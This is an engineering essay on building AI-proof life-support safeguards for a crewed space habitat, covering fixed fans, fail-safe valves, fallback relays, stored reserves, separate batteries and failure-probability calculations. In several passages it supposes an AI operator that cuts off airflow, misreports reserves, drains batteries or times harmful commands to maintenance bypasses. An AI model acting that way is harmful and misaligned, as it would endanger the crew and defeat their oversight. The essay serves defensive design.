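The example habitat can have a similar minimum for carbon dioxide removal. Suppose the first removal unit has two fans side by side. One connects straight to a protected power supply and always runs at a fixed speed. The AI operator controls only the other, so it can add airflow but can't remove what the fixed fan provides. Each fan needs a flap, like those on the Shuttle's fans, that closes when the fan stops to keep air from leaking backwards through it.

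*Designing For Human Presence in Space* (Wieland, 2005) explains that the removal equipment on the International Space Station has two beds of material that trap carbon dioxide and two that dry the air. While one carbon dioxide bed traps the gas, heat and vacuum drive the gas in the other out into space. If the AI operator could stop the valves from switching between beds, the working bed would fill up and the fan would blow air through it without removing any carbon dioxide. The protected supply therefore has to run the heaters and a timer that switches the valves, as well as the fan. A single shaft should move each bed's cabin valve and space valve together, so that no command can open both at once and let out the air.

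The next decision is how much air the fixed fan should move. A bed that strips the carbon dioxide from the air passing through it removes more gas when the air contains more. The level in the cabin therefore settles where removal equals production:

$$P = \frac{r\,V}{f\,Q}$$

Here *r* is the rate at which carbon dioxide pressure rises with no removal, 2.58 kPa a day, and *V* is the habitat's volume, 90 cubic metres. *Q* is the rate at which the unit cleans air at full output, and *f* is the fraction of full output the wiring guarantees. If one unit at full output can just keep the carbon dioxide from four people at NASA's limit of 0.4 kPa, *Q* is about 580 cubic metres a day, or 6.7 litres a second.

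| Guaranteed output of one unit | Carbon dioxide level | Level after two crew members exercise for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 kPa | 0.7 kPa |
| 50% | 0.8 kPa | 1.1 kPa |
| 25% | 1.6 kPa | 1.9 kPa |
| 20% | 2.0 kPa | 2.3 kPa |

The design's harmful level of carbon dioxide is 2 kPa, so a minimum output of 20 per cent is too low and 25 per cent leaves almost no margin. Half output is a reasonable minimum. If the agent shut down everything it could, carbon dioxide would rise from 0.4 kPa towards 0.8 kPa, nearly reaching it after a day. The earlier example of a unit left at half power overnight gave a worse result because it assumed that the unit removed a fixed amount per hour.

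If the habitat can spare the power, guaranteeing full output from the first unit is better still. The AI operator would then control only the second unit, and the average level would stay within NASA's limit even if the operator gave the worst possible commands. However, the operator could no longer turn down the first unit to save energy or reduce wear while the crew are asleep.

The trip and the timer that start the second unit are still needed with the half-output minimum, because 0.8 kPa is too high to live with for long. If the second unit failed to start, the crew would have headaches but would have more than a few hours to make the repair.

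Clean air also has to reach the people, and the Grok 4.6 agent cut it off without touching the removal units. Each compartment therefore needs a small fan on the protected supply. With all four crew members asleep in one compartment, 10 litres of air a second, less than a sixth of the normal flow, would keep carbon dioxide there within about 0.2 kPa of its level in the incoming air. The AI operator must not be able to control any damper in the fan's path.

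A mechanical regulator can maintain the oxygen supply without an oxygen sensor. If the oxygen generator stops while carbon dioxide removal continues, the total pressure falls by about 2.8 kPa a day as the crew use up oxygen. A regulator set to 53 kPa and connected to an oxygen tank would open after about 17 hours, when the oxygen pressure was about the same as at an altitude of 2,000 metres. It would then replace the oxygen the crew used. The pipe supplying the regulator should branch off upstream of every valve that the AI operator can close.

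This regulator has two weaknesses. If carbon dioxide removal also fails, the total pressure hardly falls, so the regulator stays shut while oxygen runs down. The regulator therefore depends on the removal unit's minimum. The second weakness is that it responds to a leak by feeding in pure oxygen. Replacing 5 kPa of lost air this way would raise the oxygen fraction from 35 to about 41 per cent, so the flow restrictor in the tank line has to stay.

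### What each valve does when the power fails

A minimum level of service that depends on valves can be lost in a power failure if the valves move to the wrong position. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1 in Japan on 11 March 2011. The reactor had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that works by natural circulation. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back. The tanks of such a system hold enough water for about eight hours of cooling, according to the American Nuclear Society.

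Unit 1 had two of these loops, with four valves in each. A broken pipe would have let radioactive steam escape, so an interlock closed the valves if it detected a break or if the detection circuit lost power. That made sense for preventing a leak, a must-not-work function. But the valves also controlled cooling, a must-work function. When the tsunami flooded the electrical rooms and cut all power, the interlock closed the valves although no pipe had broken.

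Accounts differ on how far the valves closed. The Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), which records a sub-committee's discussions and is not the council's official opinion, estimates that they shut almost completely and that the condenser stopped working. *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, concludes that the two inner valves of one loop stayed partly open. The water in that loop's tank had dropped from about 80 to 65 per cent, which suggests that the loop did some cooling after the tsunami.

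The operators had little idea what the condenser was doing. At 18:18, after some indicator lamps had come back on, they opened two valves and saw steam, a sign that the water in the tank was boiling. The steam soon stopped. They feared, among other things, that the tank had run dry, and they closed one of the valves at 18:25. They reopened it at 21:30. According to the Science Council of Japan, the site director did not realise that the condenser had failed until about 23:50, eight hours after the tsunami.

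The other five reactors had a different cooling system, whose isolation valves stayed in position when power failed. The sub-committee believes that valves that behaved this way at unit 1 would have given about eight more hours of cooling and delayed the meltdown. This assumes the valves were open when power failed, since a closed valve would have stayed closed. The operators had been closing and reopening one of them to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, so it could have been closed at that moment.

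That objection matters more with an AI operator, because a valve that holds its position stays where the agent last set it. The Shuttle's main oxygen and nitrogen supply valves worked this way, which was reasonable with a trained crew at the switches. In the example habitat, a spring should open the valve that admits air to the first removal unit, and another should close any valve that leads to space, so that neither position depends on what the agent last did.

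The crew also need to see, without asking the agent, whether the minimum is working. A lightweight vane in the air duct can close a contact and turn on a lamp beside the unit when air is flowing. A separate carbon dioxide sensor can turn on a second lamp to warn them if the air is flowing through a bed full of carbon dioxide.

### A simple controller that takes over

Living at the wired minimum for weeks would be uncomfortable. A fallback controller can improve on that minimum by running the plant normally on a fixed program whenever the AI operator is unavailable.

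Makers of medical devices that automatically adjust a patient's oxygen or drugs face a similar problem. Their main American guide is the US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, a drug pump whose sensor comes loose can alert the staff and keep delivering the drug at a preset rate. Engineers call this open-loop control because the pump no longer adjusts the dose to a measurement.

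Open-loop control suits carbon dioxide removal better than it suits dosing most drugs. Too much of a sedative can kill, but removing more carbon dioxide than necessary only wastes power. The habitat's fallback controller could run one removal unit at full output, which would hold the average carbon dioxide level at 0.4 kPa without a sensor. Too much oxygen creates a fire hazard, so the oxygen fallback still needs a measurement or a mechanical regulator. The temperature fallback can be very crude. Shuttle crews, for example, could push a pin through the arm of the cabin's temperature valve to hold it at one of four settings.

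The FDA also recommends limits that the automatic controller cannot exceed, such as a maximum dose or rate of change. For example, it says a machine delivering anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21 per cent oxygen. A habitat designer should not copy that number, because at a pressure of 55 kPa, air with 21 per cent oxygen provides about as little oxygen as the air at 4,900 metres.

An AI operator makes it harder to decide when the fallback should start. In many machines, the main controller sends a regular signal, and a timer starts the backup if the signal stops. This would detect a crashed agent but not a misled one, which could switch off the air supply and still send its signal on time. The FDA's definition has the same limitation, because it requires the device to detect a fault first. In the example habitat, the state of the air should therefore also be able to trigger the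 fallback.

A single relay can keep life support running without the AI operator by switching the equipment to a fallback controller. While the relay's coil has current, it connects the operator's commands to the equipment. The current passes through three contacts in series. The first opens if carbon dioxide exceeds 1 kPa, the second if the operator's regular signal stops, and the third when a crew member presses a button. If any of them opens, a spring moves the relay and connects the fallback controller instead. The relay stays there until a crew member resets it by hand. Otherwise, the AI operator could regain control as soon as the air improved and repeat its mistake.

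The fallback controller must have its own setpoints, stored where the AI operator cannot write to them. If it copied the AI operator's latest values, it would keep any bad setpoint among them. It should also run on different hardware from the AI operator, unlike the ordinary loops in Yokogawa's new controller, which share hardware with the AI.

People must also be able to take over from a fallback mode. The FDA says the device should not impede them, and that designers should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. Makers should test whether users can do what the fallback requires. The device should also show users why it changed mode, what it had been delivering and how to fix the problem. For the habitat, the fallback controller could print the last day's carbon dioxide levels and fan speeds from its own sensors. The crew may be taking over because the agent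 was wrong, so these readings would be more reliable than the agent's summary, though slower to read.

Automatic control can also hide a problem until it is too late for an easy response. The FDA warns that a machine may keep a patient's readings steady by giving more and more treatment, so that no alarm sounds while the patient gets worse. An AI operator could compensate for a failing removal unit in the same way, by gradually raising its power. The cabin air would look normal until the unit reached its maximum. A meter showing how hard each unit was working would give the crew an earlier warning.

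The guidance is not binding and makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. Its advice on fallback modes still applies to an AI operator, because a preset rate works the same way whatever kind of controller ran before it.

### Supplies that need no controller

A ventilated patient may have only a minute before harm if the ventilator stops, so the first reserve has to work by itself. Intensive care ventilators typically have a valve between the breathing tube and the room, which the machine holds closed during normal operation. If the machine loses power or gas, the valve opens and the patient can breathe room air. This helps only patients who can breathe for themselves, and those who need extra oxygen may still deteriorate.

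For everyone else, staff keep a hand-squeezed bag at the bedside. Squeezing it pushes air through a one-way valve into the patient's lungs. When the hand relaxes, the elastic bag springs back and refills with air from the room. It needs no electricity or compressed gas, though staff can connect oxygen to it. A trained person needs to reach the bed within about a minute and stay there until the machine is working again.

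The habitat can't draw air from outside, so it must carry every reserve on board. Early spacecraft carried reserve oxygen. Wieland lists a backup tank on Mercury with the same 1.8 kg capacity as the main one, and a small bottle under each ejection seat on Gemini. The Apollo command module had a tank holding 1.7 kg of oxygen for re-entry, after the crew had discarded the main tanks. At NASA's current estimate of oxygen use per person, that would last three people about 17 hours.

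Stored oxygen buys little time by itself, however, because carbon dioxide reaches a harmful level first. The habitat's designer should spend mass on absorbents before adding much oxygen. A common absorbent is lithium hydroxide, which combines with carbon dioxide to form lithium carbonate and water:

$$2\,\text{LiOH} + \text{CO}_2 \rightarrow \text{Li}_2\text{CO}_3 + \text{H}_2\text{O}$$

By this reaction, 1 kg of lithium hydroxide can take up at most 0.92 kg of carbon dioxide. Not all of it reacts in practice, so suppose the crew get three quarters of that, or 0.69 kg. If the habitat has *N* canisters that each hold *m* kilograms, and the crew produce 4.16 kg of carbon dioxide a day, the reserve lasts

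$$t = \frac{0.69\,N\,m}{4.16}\ \text{days}$$

Ten 3 kg canisters would last five days if the crew changed them every 12 hours. If the wired minimum were still removing half of the carbon dioxide at 0.4 kPa, they would last ten days. The Shuttle could carry up to 30 spares, and its crews changed canisters once or twice a day. But on a long mission, absorbents can't replace a repair, because six months without removal units would take more than a tonne of lithium hydroxide.

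Canisters also need moving air. To hold carbon dioxide at 1 kPa, about 2.7 litres of air a second must pass through the absorbent. A small battery-powered or hand-turned fan could move that much. On a disabled submarine, survivors can instead hang up curtains filled with lithium hydroxide and rely on natural air currents to carry air past them. That would be unreliable in orbit because warm air does not rise in weightlessness, as Sadowski points out about cooling. The still air around a curtain would soon lose its carbon dioxide while the gas built up in the rest of the cabin.

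All five compartments should take the same canisters. On Apollo 13, the square canisters from the command module did not fit the round openings in the lunar module, so the crew had to improvise a filter.

| Reserve in the example habitat | What it needs | What it gives four people |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin air | Nothing | 15 hours before carbon dioxide rises from 0.4 to 2 kPa |
| One 3 kg lithium hydroxide canister | A small fan | 12 hours of carbon dioxide removal |
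| 10 kg of stored oxygen | A mechanical regulator | 3 days of oxygen |
| One oxygen candle | A person to light it | Just over a day of oxygen |

An AI operator cannot switch off any of these reserves, but it might persuade the crew to waste them. It could announce a test that uses up six canisters, or report a full store when the shelves are empty. The crew should keep the canisters in sealed bags that they can count, and record each one on paper. They also need a carbon dioxide alarm that works independently of the AI and can wake them, because they can't use a canister while they are all asleep.

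### Oxygen candles and HMS Tireless

An oxygen candle is a metal canister containing a solid block, mostly sodium chlorate mixed with iron powder. Burning iron heats the chlorate, which breaks down and releases oxygen. NASA's *Investigation, Analysis, and Testing of Self-contained Oxygen Generators* (2008) describes a type that gives about 2,600 litres in 45 to 60 minutes. A person lights it by striking a pin with their palm, which fires a small cartridge into the top of the block. Lighting it involves no software, so an AI operator could not do it without a person's help.

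In the habitat, one oxygen candle would add about 3 kPa of oxygen, a little more than the crew use in a day. The crew would have to leave the hatches open, because the same amount of oxygen in one sealed compartment would add 15 kPa. That would raise the oxygen fraction to nearly 50 per cent and the pressure far above the 60 kPa at which the relief valve opens.

Oxygen candles have a long record of safe use, but they can fail violently. On 21 March 2007, the crew of the British submarine HMS Tireless lit one during a routine drill under the Arctic ice. It exploded, killing Paul McCann and Anthony Huntrod and injuring a third sailor. The board of inquiry did not establish the exact cause but thought it was most likely oil inside the canister, possibly made worse by cracks, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MoD publishes HMS Tireless board of inquiry* (2008).

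The NASA investigators, who were considering a nearly identical candle as a spacecraft backup, tried to reproduce the explosion. In one test, 100 millilitres of oil in a cracked candle caused damage similar to that on the submarine. In another, 50 millilitres was enough because the vents were partly blocked. Both canisters burst less than a second after ignition, too fast for anyone to react. Other cracked candles with 100 millilitres of oil did less damage, so the result also depended on where the oil and cracks were. The candles had pressure relief devices, but the investigators concluded that no practical relief device could make a contaminated candle safe.

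The armed forces minister, Ainsworth (2008), said in *Written ministerial statement* that the ministry had considered this candle substantially safer than the older Mark V. But how people handled it mattered as much as its design. The Independent reported that the board found failures in how the ministry bought, transported and stored the candles. Booler (2009), in *MoD's 'complacency' led to sub deaths*, reported that the coroner said "systematic failures" had led to the candles' contamination and damage.

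A stored reserve can therefore become dangerous without any controller acting on it. Candles are also hard to test, because lighting one uses it up. The habitat's crew could light a few from each batch before launch, then protect the rest from knocks and oil and discard any with a damaged seal. After the accident, the Navy restricted candles to emergency use. That exposes fewer people to a bad candle, but a crew may never have lit a real one before they need it. Inert training candles with a working striker would let crews practise most of the procedure.

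For the habitat, compressed oxygen behind a mechanical regulator looks like the better first reserve, because it starts without a person and its pressure gauge shows how much is left. High-pressure oxygen has its own fire hazards, and a leak can empty a tank. A small stock of oxygen candles in another compartment would provide a backup if that happened.

### Stopping the equipment for fire or repair

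The crew need to be able to stop a removal unit for a fire or a repair without giving the AI operator a way to stop it.

The simplest arrangement is a hand switch that connects the protected supply to either the first removal unit or the second, with no "off" position. If the first unit needs repair, the crew turn the switch, and the second unit gets the guaranteed minimum. The second unit therefore also needs a fixed fan and a valve timer. Even if the agent persuaded someone to turn the switch needlessly, one unit would still have power. The airflow lamps belong beside the switch, so that nobody moves the supply to a broken unit.

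Before taking a unit apart, a crew member should lock that unit's isolating switch open and keep the key, so that neither a trip nor the AI operator can start a fan while someone has a hand in it. The crew should also fit an absorbent canister first, in case the other unit fails during the repair. Sadowski warns that Shuttle crews should turn off both cabin fans when changing canisters, because the fans had blown lithium hydroxide dust into people's eyes and noses.

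To cut the power in a fire, each removal unit can have a thermal fuse, a link that melts when the unit gets too hot. The fuse responds only to heat, so a false fire report cannot trigger it. Once the fuse has melted, the unit stays off until someone replaces the fuse. The trip then starts the second unit when carbon dioxide rises, or the crew can move the supply by hand sooner. If both units are burning, the crew will have to open the main breaker and rely on the canisters. Starting from 0.8 kPa, they would have about 11 hours to get the first canister working.

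The ventilation fans need different treatment, because they have to stop quickly in smoke and start again before stale air builds up. A wired smoke detector can stop them and start a clockwork timer. After an hour, the timer restarts the fans unless a crew member has checked for smoke and wound it again. If all four people were in one compartment, that hour would add about 0.5 kPa of carbon dioxide, which they could tolerate. An automatic restart could spread smoke if the fire was still burning and nobody could reach the timer. A second smoke detector could block the restart, but if it stuck in the alarm position, the fans would stay off while carbon dioxide built up around the sleeping crew. The restart should go ahead, because a person can wind the timer again to delay it, but a sleeping crew would not notice a stuck detector. A loud alarm should sound a few minutes before the fans restart.

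## Separate power, sensors and wiring, and how to calculate their benefit

The example habitat's fixed fans, fallback relay and carbon dioxide alarm are useful only if they keep working when the main equipment fails. If they all run on one circuit, one blown fuse stops them together. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup. Separating the equipment makes such failures rarer, and a short calculation shows by how much. The usual calculation assumes that dangerous commands arrive at random, but an AI operator's commands may not.

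### How one fault disables several backups

On 13 June 2007, the three computers that controlled the Russian part of the International Space Station all lost power at once, although they were meant to back one another up. The station's atmosphere control system stopped working, and the autopilot could no longer fire the thrusters that held the station steady. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007) traces the failure to a single "power off" line that ran from a power monitor to all three computers. The designers had added the line to protect the computers from power surges. Water from a faulty dehumidifier condensed on the connectors and corroded them, causing a short circuit that switched off all three computers.

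The crew got the computers running again within a week by bypassing the monitor with jumper cables, which left the computers exposed to real surges. According to *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash*, the computers also oversaw vital life support hardware. Moisture from one life support machine had therefore caused a protective device to disable the computers that oversaw others.

Making the backup different from the main system helps with some common causes. NASA warns in its human-rating requirements that a second unit of the same design may be no help if unanticipated conditions made the first one fail. The habitat's two removal units are identical, so a vapour that ruins the absorbent in one will probably ruin it in the other. The lithium hydroxide canisters work by a different chemical reaction and might survive. NASA calls this use of a different design dissimilar redundancy,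 and its examples include the Soyuz capsule's backup method of re-entry and the batteries that keep critical systems running when the main electrical supply fails.

Backups with different designs can still share a weak point. NASA gives the example of backups whose power cables all run through one conduit, so cutting the conduit would cut power to all of them. It also warns that extra equipment adds complexity, which can make the whole system less safe.

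In the Philips V60 ventilator, which supports patients who can breathe on their own but need help, a single power fault could disable both the machine and its alarm. According to the FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls All V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators for Power Issue* (2022), a fluctuation in the internal power could restart the backup alarm controller, and the ventilator might then shut down without any alarm. Philips Respironics began recalling 56,671 machines in the United States in March 2022. By 14 April 2022, there were reports of four injuries and one death associated with the recalled machines.

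Brusco (2022) reported that the fault involved the circuit controlling the 35-volt supply to both the ventilator and its alarm. Philips expected fewer than one silent shutdown in a million uses a year. When one did happen, the backup alarm gave no protection because the fault that stopped the ventilator also silenced the alarm. The FDA's *Philips Respironics Recalls V60 and V60 Plus Ventilators* describes another recall, over power management boards that did not meet ventilator standards.

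Philips let hospitals keep using the ventilators but advised them to connect a remote alarm, monitor the patient's blood oxygen and keep another means of ventilation within reach. A blood oxygen monitor with its own battery shares almost nothing with the faulty circuit, and it would detect the effect on the patient whatever had gone wrong in the ventilator.

### What a backup must not share

Power is the most obvious thing that a system and its backup can share, but the habitat's designer has to check at least seven.

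| Shared item | How one fault can disable both | Arrangement in the example habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A flat battery silences two alarms | A separate battery for each alarm |
| Sensor | A false reading misleads the controller and the trip | Separate sensors in the same air |
| Cable route | A fire burns through both cables | Routes on opposite sides of the hull |
| Cooling | A stopped fan lets both cabinets overheat | Interlock electronics that lose heat through the hull, without a fan |
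| Clock | A wrong date upsets timers in both systems | A separate clockwork or electronic timer for the interlocks |
| Network | A flood of messages delays both systems | A dedicated wire for each interlock signal |
| People's assumptions | Both designs use the same wrong number | Two people who work out the trip points separately |

An AI operator can exploit several of these without touching an interlock. If it controls the cooling, it can overheat the interlock cabinet. If it can set the habitat's clock, it might keep restarting the timer that switches on the second removal unit after 24 hours of high carbon dioxide. The designer therefore has to trace everything an interlock depends on, including items that look harmless on the list of commands.

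Shared assumptions are the hardest to find because tracing the wiring does not reveal them. If both trips are specified with a carbon dioxide limit copied from sea-level conditions, they will activate at the same wrong level, even if their sensors come from different makers and run on separate batteries.

### A power layout for the example habitat

Power should reach the interlocks and the guaranteed life support without passing through any switch that the AI operator controls. The habitat's main supply can divide into three branches:

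```
            Solar arrays and main batteries
                          |
                     Main supply
                          |
      +-------------------+-------------------+
      |                   |                   |
 AI-switched          Protected           Two fixed
 breakers             supply              chargers
      |                   |                   |
 Adjustable fans,     Guaranteed fan,     +---+---+
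 oxygen generator,    heaters and valve   |       |
 AI operator's        timer of one      Battery Battery
 computer             removal unit;       A       B
                      small fan in        |       |
                      each compartment  Sensor, Sensor,

relay,  relay,

alarm   alarm
```

The AI operator can open every breaker in the left-hand branch, including the one for its own computer, but it has no switch in the other two branches. On the protected supply, the crew's hand switch chooses which removal unit gets the guaranteed power, and the carbon dioxide trip can add the second unit.

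Each interlock battery has its own charger, with a diode that lets current flow into the battery but not back to the main supply. Without the diodes, a heavy load elsewhere could drain the batteries. The chargers accept no commands, and no other equipment plugs into the batteries. Each battery has its own fuse, and no single line can switch off both batteries, which avoids the mistake in the station's power monitor.

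Suppose the equipment on one battery uses 10 watts with every relay, lamp and alarm on. The designer should use this maximum because an AI operator might keep the alarms sounding to drain the battery. The crew could live for five days on ten lithium hydroxide canisters, and they need a working alarm throughout. Powering the equipment for that long takes 1.2 kilowatt-hours, or about 8 kg of lithium batteries at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. If a carbon dioxide removal unit uses 600 watts, running it for the same five days would take nearly half a tonne of batteries. It therefore makes sense to give the interlocks their own batteries and rely on canisters if all other power fails.

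The AI operator could still drain the main batteries by running every heater and fan it controls. A relay that responds to low voltage can disconnect the AI-switched branch while the batteries still hold enough energy for the protected supply. Running a 600-watt removal unit for a day would take a reserve of 14.4 kilowatt-hours. If the AI operator also aims the solar arrays, the crew need a way to aim them by hand.

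The designer should also consider what each relay does when its battery is flat. The original carbon dioxide relay needed current to start the second removal unit. It would be safer to reverse it, so that current holds a contact open while the air is good and a spring closes the contact when carbon dioxide rises or the battery fails. A flat battery would then start the second unit even when the air is good. An alarm can't be reversed in this way, because it needs power to sound.

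The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes the same principle in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which tells inspectors to look for arrangements that stop anything from interfering with the services a safety system relies on. But splitting the power supply adds mass, so a designer needs to know whether a second battery does more good than, say, a third alarm.

### The chance that a device fails when the crew need it

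An alarm can stop working months before anyone notices, because it is rarely triggered. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and it lasts until a test or a real emergency reveals it. They measure the risk by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the device does not work when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the usual formulas for this average in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*.

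Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. If the device worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed *t* hours later is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

The approximation is good while λ*t* is small. The chance starts at zero just after a test and climbs to λτ just before the next one, so its average is half of that:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}\lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

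If a component has one dangerous failure per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), λτ is 0.00876 and its average chance of failing on demand is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230. Testing twice as often would halve that chance. A trip works only if the sensor, relay and removal unit all work, so its chance of failure is roughly the sum of theirs.

Suppose the habitat has two alarms and either one is enough to wake the crew. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed at time *t* is (λ*t*)<sup>2</sup>, and the average is

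$$\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}(\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^2}{3}$$

This gives 0.000026, or about 1 in 39,000. When the crew test both alarms on the same day, both are most likely to be dead late in the year, so simply squaring 0.0044 gives a figure that is too low, 0.000019.

On paper, the second alarm reduces the risk by a factor of about 170, mainly because the calculation assumes that the two alarms fail independently.

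### How common causes change the result

The standard correction assumes that a fraction β of dangerous failures disables both devices at once. Those failures behave like a single extra device with failure rate βλ, while the remainder stay independent:

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\left((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\right)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

With β at 5 per cent, the first term is (0.95 × 0.00876)<sup>2</sup> ÷ 3, or 0.000023. The second is 0.05 × 0.00876 ÷ 2, or 0.00022. The total is 0.00024, and nine tenths of it comes from common causes. The second alarm reduces the risk by a factor of 18 instead of 170.

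Even 5 per cent may be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and concluded that common-cause failures were more frequent than reliability calculations usually assumed.

| Equipment | Earlier value of β | Value after the field study |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure relief valves | 5% | 11% |
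| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, used the field study to update the values in an industry handbook. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common cause failures for certain equipment. A sealed cabin has humid air, though no sea spray, and the same four people maintain everything in it. A designer without evidence from the habitat itself should therefore use the higher values.

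With β at 15 per cent, the average for two alarms rises to 0.00068, only six or seven times better than one alarm. A third or fourth identical alarm would hardly help, because the common cause term would stay the same and limit the total improvement to 1/β, or about seven times. An alarm of a different type should help more, although nobody can calculate the new β in advance.

The same arithmetic shows the value of a separate battery. Suppose a battery is flat 1 per cent of the time. If both alarms use one battery, Lundteigen and Rausand's method treats it as another link in the chain, which adds 0.01 to the total. If each alarm has its own battery, a flat battery leaves no working alarm only when the other battery is also flat or the other alarm has failed.

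| Arrangement | Average chance that no alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| One alarm, perfect power | 1 in 230 |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 1 in 39,000 |
| Two alarms, 5% common cause | 1 in 4,100 |
| Two alarms, 15% common cause | 1 in 1,500 |
| Two alarms, 5% common cause, one shared battery | 1 in 98 |
| Two alarms, 5% common cause, a battery each | 1 in 2,400 |

Two alarms on a shared battery are less reliable than one alarm with perfect power. In this example, adding a second battery makes failure of both alarms 24 times less likely, while adding a third alarm to the shared battery would barely help. Separate batteries can still fail from a common cause. If 5 per cent of battery failures affected both, the chance of losing both alarms would rise to about 1 in 1,100.

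Staggering the test dates costs even less than a battery. If the crew test one alarm in January and the other in July, a fault common to both can stay hidden for at most six months, provided they check the other alarm as soon as they find one dead. With perfect power and 5 per cent of faults having a common cause, this halves the average from 0.00024 to 0.00012.

### When the AI operator chooses the moment

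An average of 0.0044 means that the device is not working for about 38 hours in a typical year. This average equals the chance of failure on demand only if the demand is equally likely to come at any hour. That is a reasonable assumption for a cracked pipe, because the state of the alarm does not affect when the pipe cracks. But an AI operator can read maintenance logs, and the timing of its commands may depend on what they show.

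If the AI sent a dangerous command every day instead of once a year, the yearly chance of harm behind a single interlock would only double, because a working interlock stops every command. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using the average probability of failure for protection that is needed less than once a year. With one dangerous command a year, the yearly chance of harm is about 0.0044. With daily commands, almost every hidden failure would be followed by a command before the next test, and the chance would rise to λτ, or 0.0088.

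Timing matters far more. Suppose the crew bypass the interlock for eight hours a month, or 1.1 per cent of the time, to test and clean its sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, add such downtime to the average as a separate term, which gives 0.0044 + 0.011, or about 1 in 65. The planned bypass already contributes more than twice as much risk as hidden failures.

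That sum still assumes random timing. If a share *w* of the dangerous commands comes during the bypass, the chance that the interlock fails to stop a dangerous command is

$$P = w + (1-w)\times 0.0044$$

| Share of dangerous commands sent during the bypass | Chance that the interlock fails to stop one |
|---|---|
| 1.1%, as random timing would give | 1 in 65 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 100% | Certain |

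A hostile agent could wait for the bypass, but the share can also rise without hostile intent. An agent is more likely to make a mistake during maintenance, when readings look odd, equipment is in unusual positions, and the log fills with notes that may be wrong or out of date. An attacker who writes to the agent could also mention the maintenance schedule.

A second interlock reduces the risk while one is bypassed. Suppose there are two, 5 per cent of failures disable both, and the crew bypass each for eight hours a month but never both together. If dangerous commands come at random times, the chance that neither interlock works is 0.00033. If they all come while one interlock is bypassed, the chance rises to 0.0044. That is 13 times higher, but the crew still have a working interlock 99.6 per cent of the time.

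NASA's human-rating requirements, like its space station rules, cover an operator error on top of an existing failure. The human-rating requirements define an operator as a human, but the habitat's designer should apply the rule to the AI agent too. For each planned bypass, the designer should separately calculate the crew's chance of survival, assuming the dangerous command arrives during the bypass. Disconnecting the agent's commands during the bypass protects the crew better than hiding the schedule from the agent, which could infer the work from sensor readings or crew messages.

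A sequence of commands can make the calculation wrong in the same way. The calculation for two batteries multiplied 0.01 by 0.01, which assumes that the batteries go flat independently. If the AI operator could switch off both chargers, wait until the batteries ran down and then stop carbon dioxide removal, both batteries would almost certainly be flat. Batteries with a lower failure rate would not help. The power layout prevents this sequence because the chargers have no switch that the AI operator can reach. This separation works without any estimate of how the AI operator will behave.

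For the same reason, it is hard to assign the AI operator its own failure probability. ONR says a computer-based safety system must pass about 46,000 tests without a failure to support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The tests must be random samples of real conditions, and the system must start each one in the same state. Attackers choose their messages deliberately, and an agent that remembers earlier shifts starts each one in a different state, so even 46,000 shifts without a failure would be weak evidence that it would handle an attacker's next message safely.

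### Whether two AI models count as independent

A designer might add a second AI model that has to approve each command before it reaches the plant. If the operator sends a bad command in 10 per cent of difficult situations and the checker approves a bad command in 5 per cent, independence would mean that only 0.5 per cent get through both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models whose errors are correlated:

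$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero for independent models and rises as the errors coincide more often. With ρ at 0.36, 2.9 per cent of the bad commands would get through, almost six times as many as if the errors were independent. With ρ at 0.26, 2.2 per cent would get through.

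Those two correlations come from their experiment, in which 15 open-weight models judged whether the same claims were true. The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more than the choice of family.

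Other tests also found that different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A designer therefore cannot expect better models to fail independently, even though they will make fewer mistakes.

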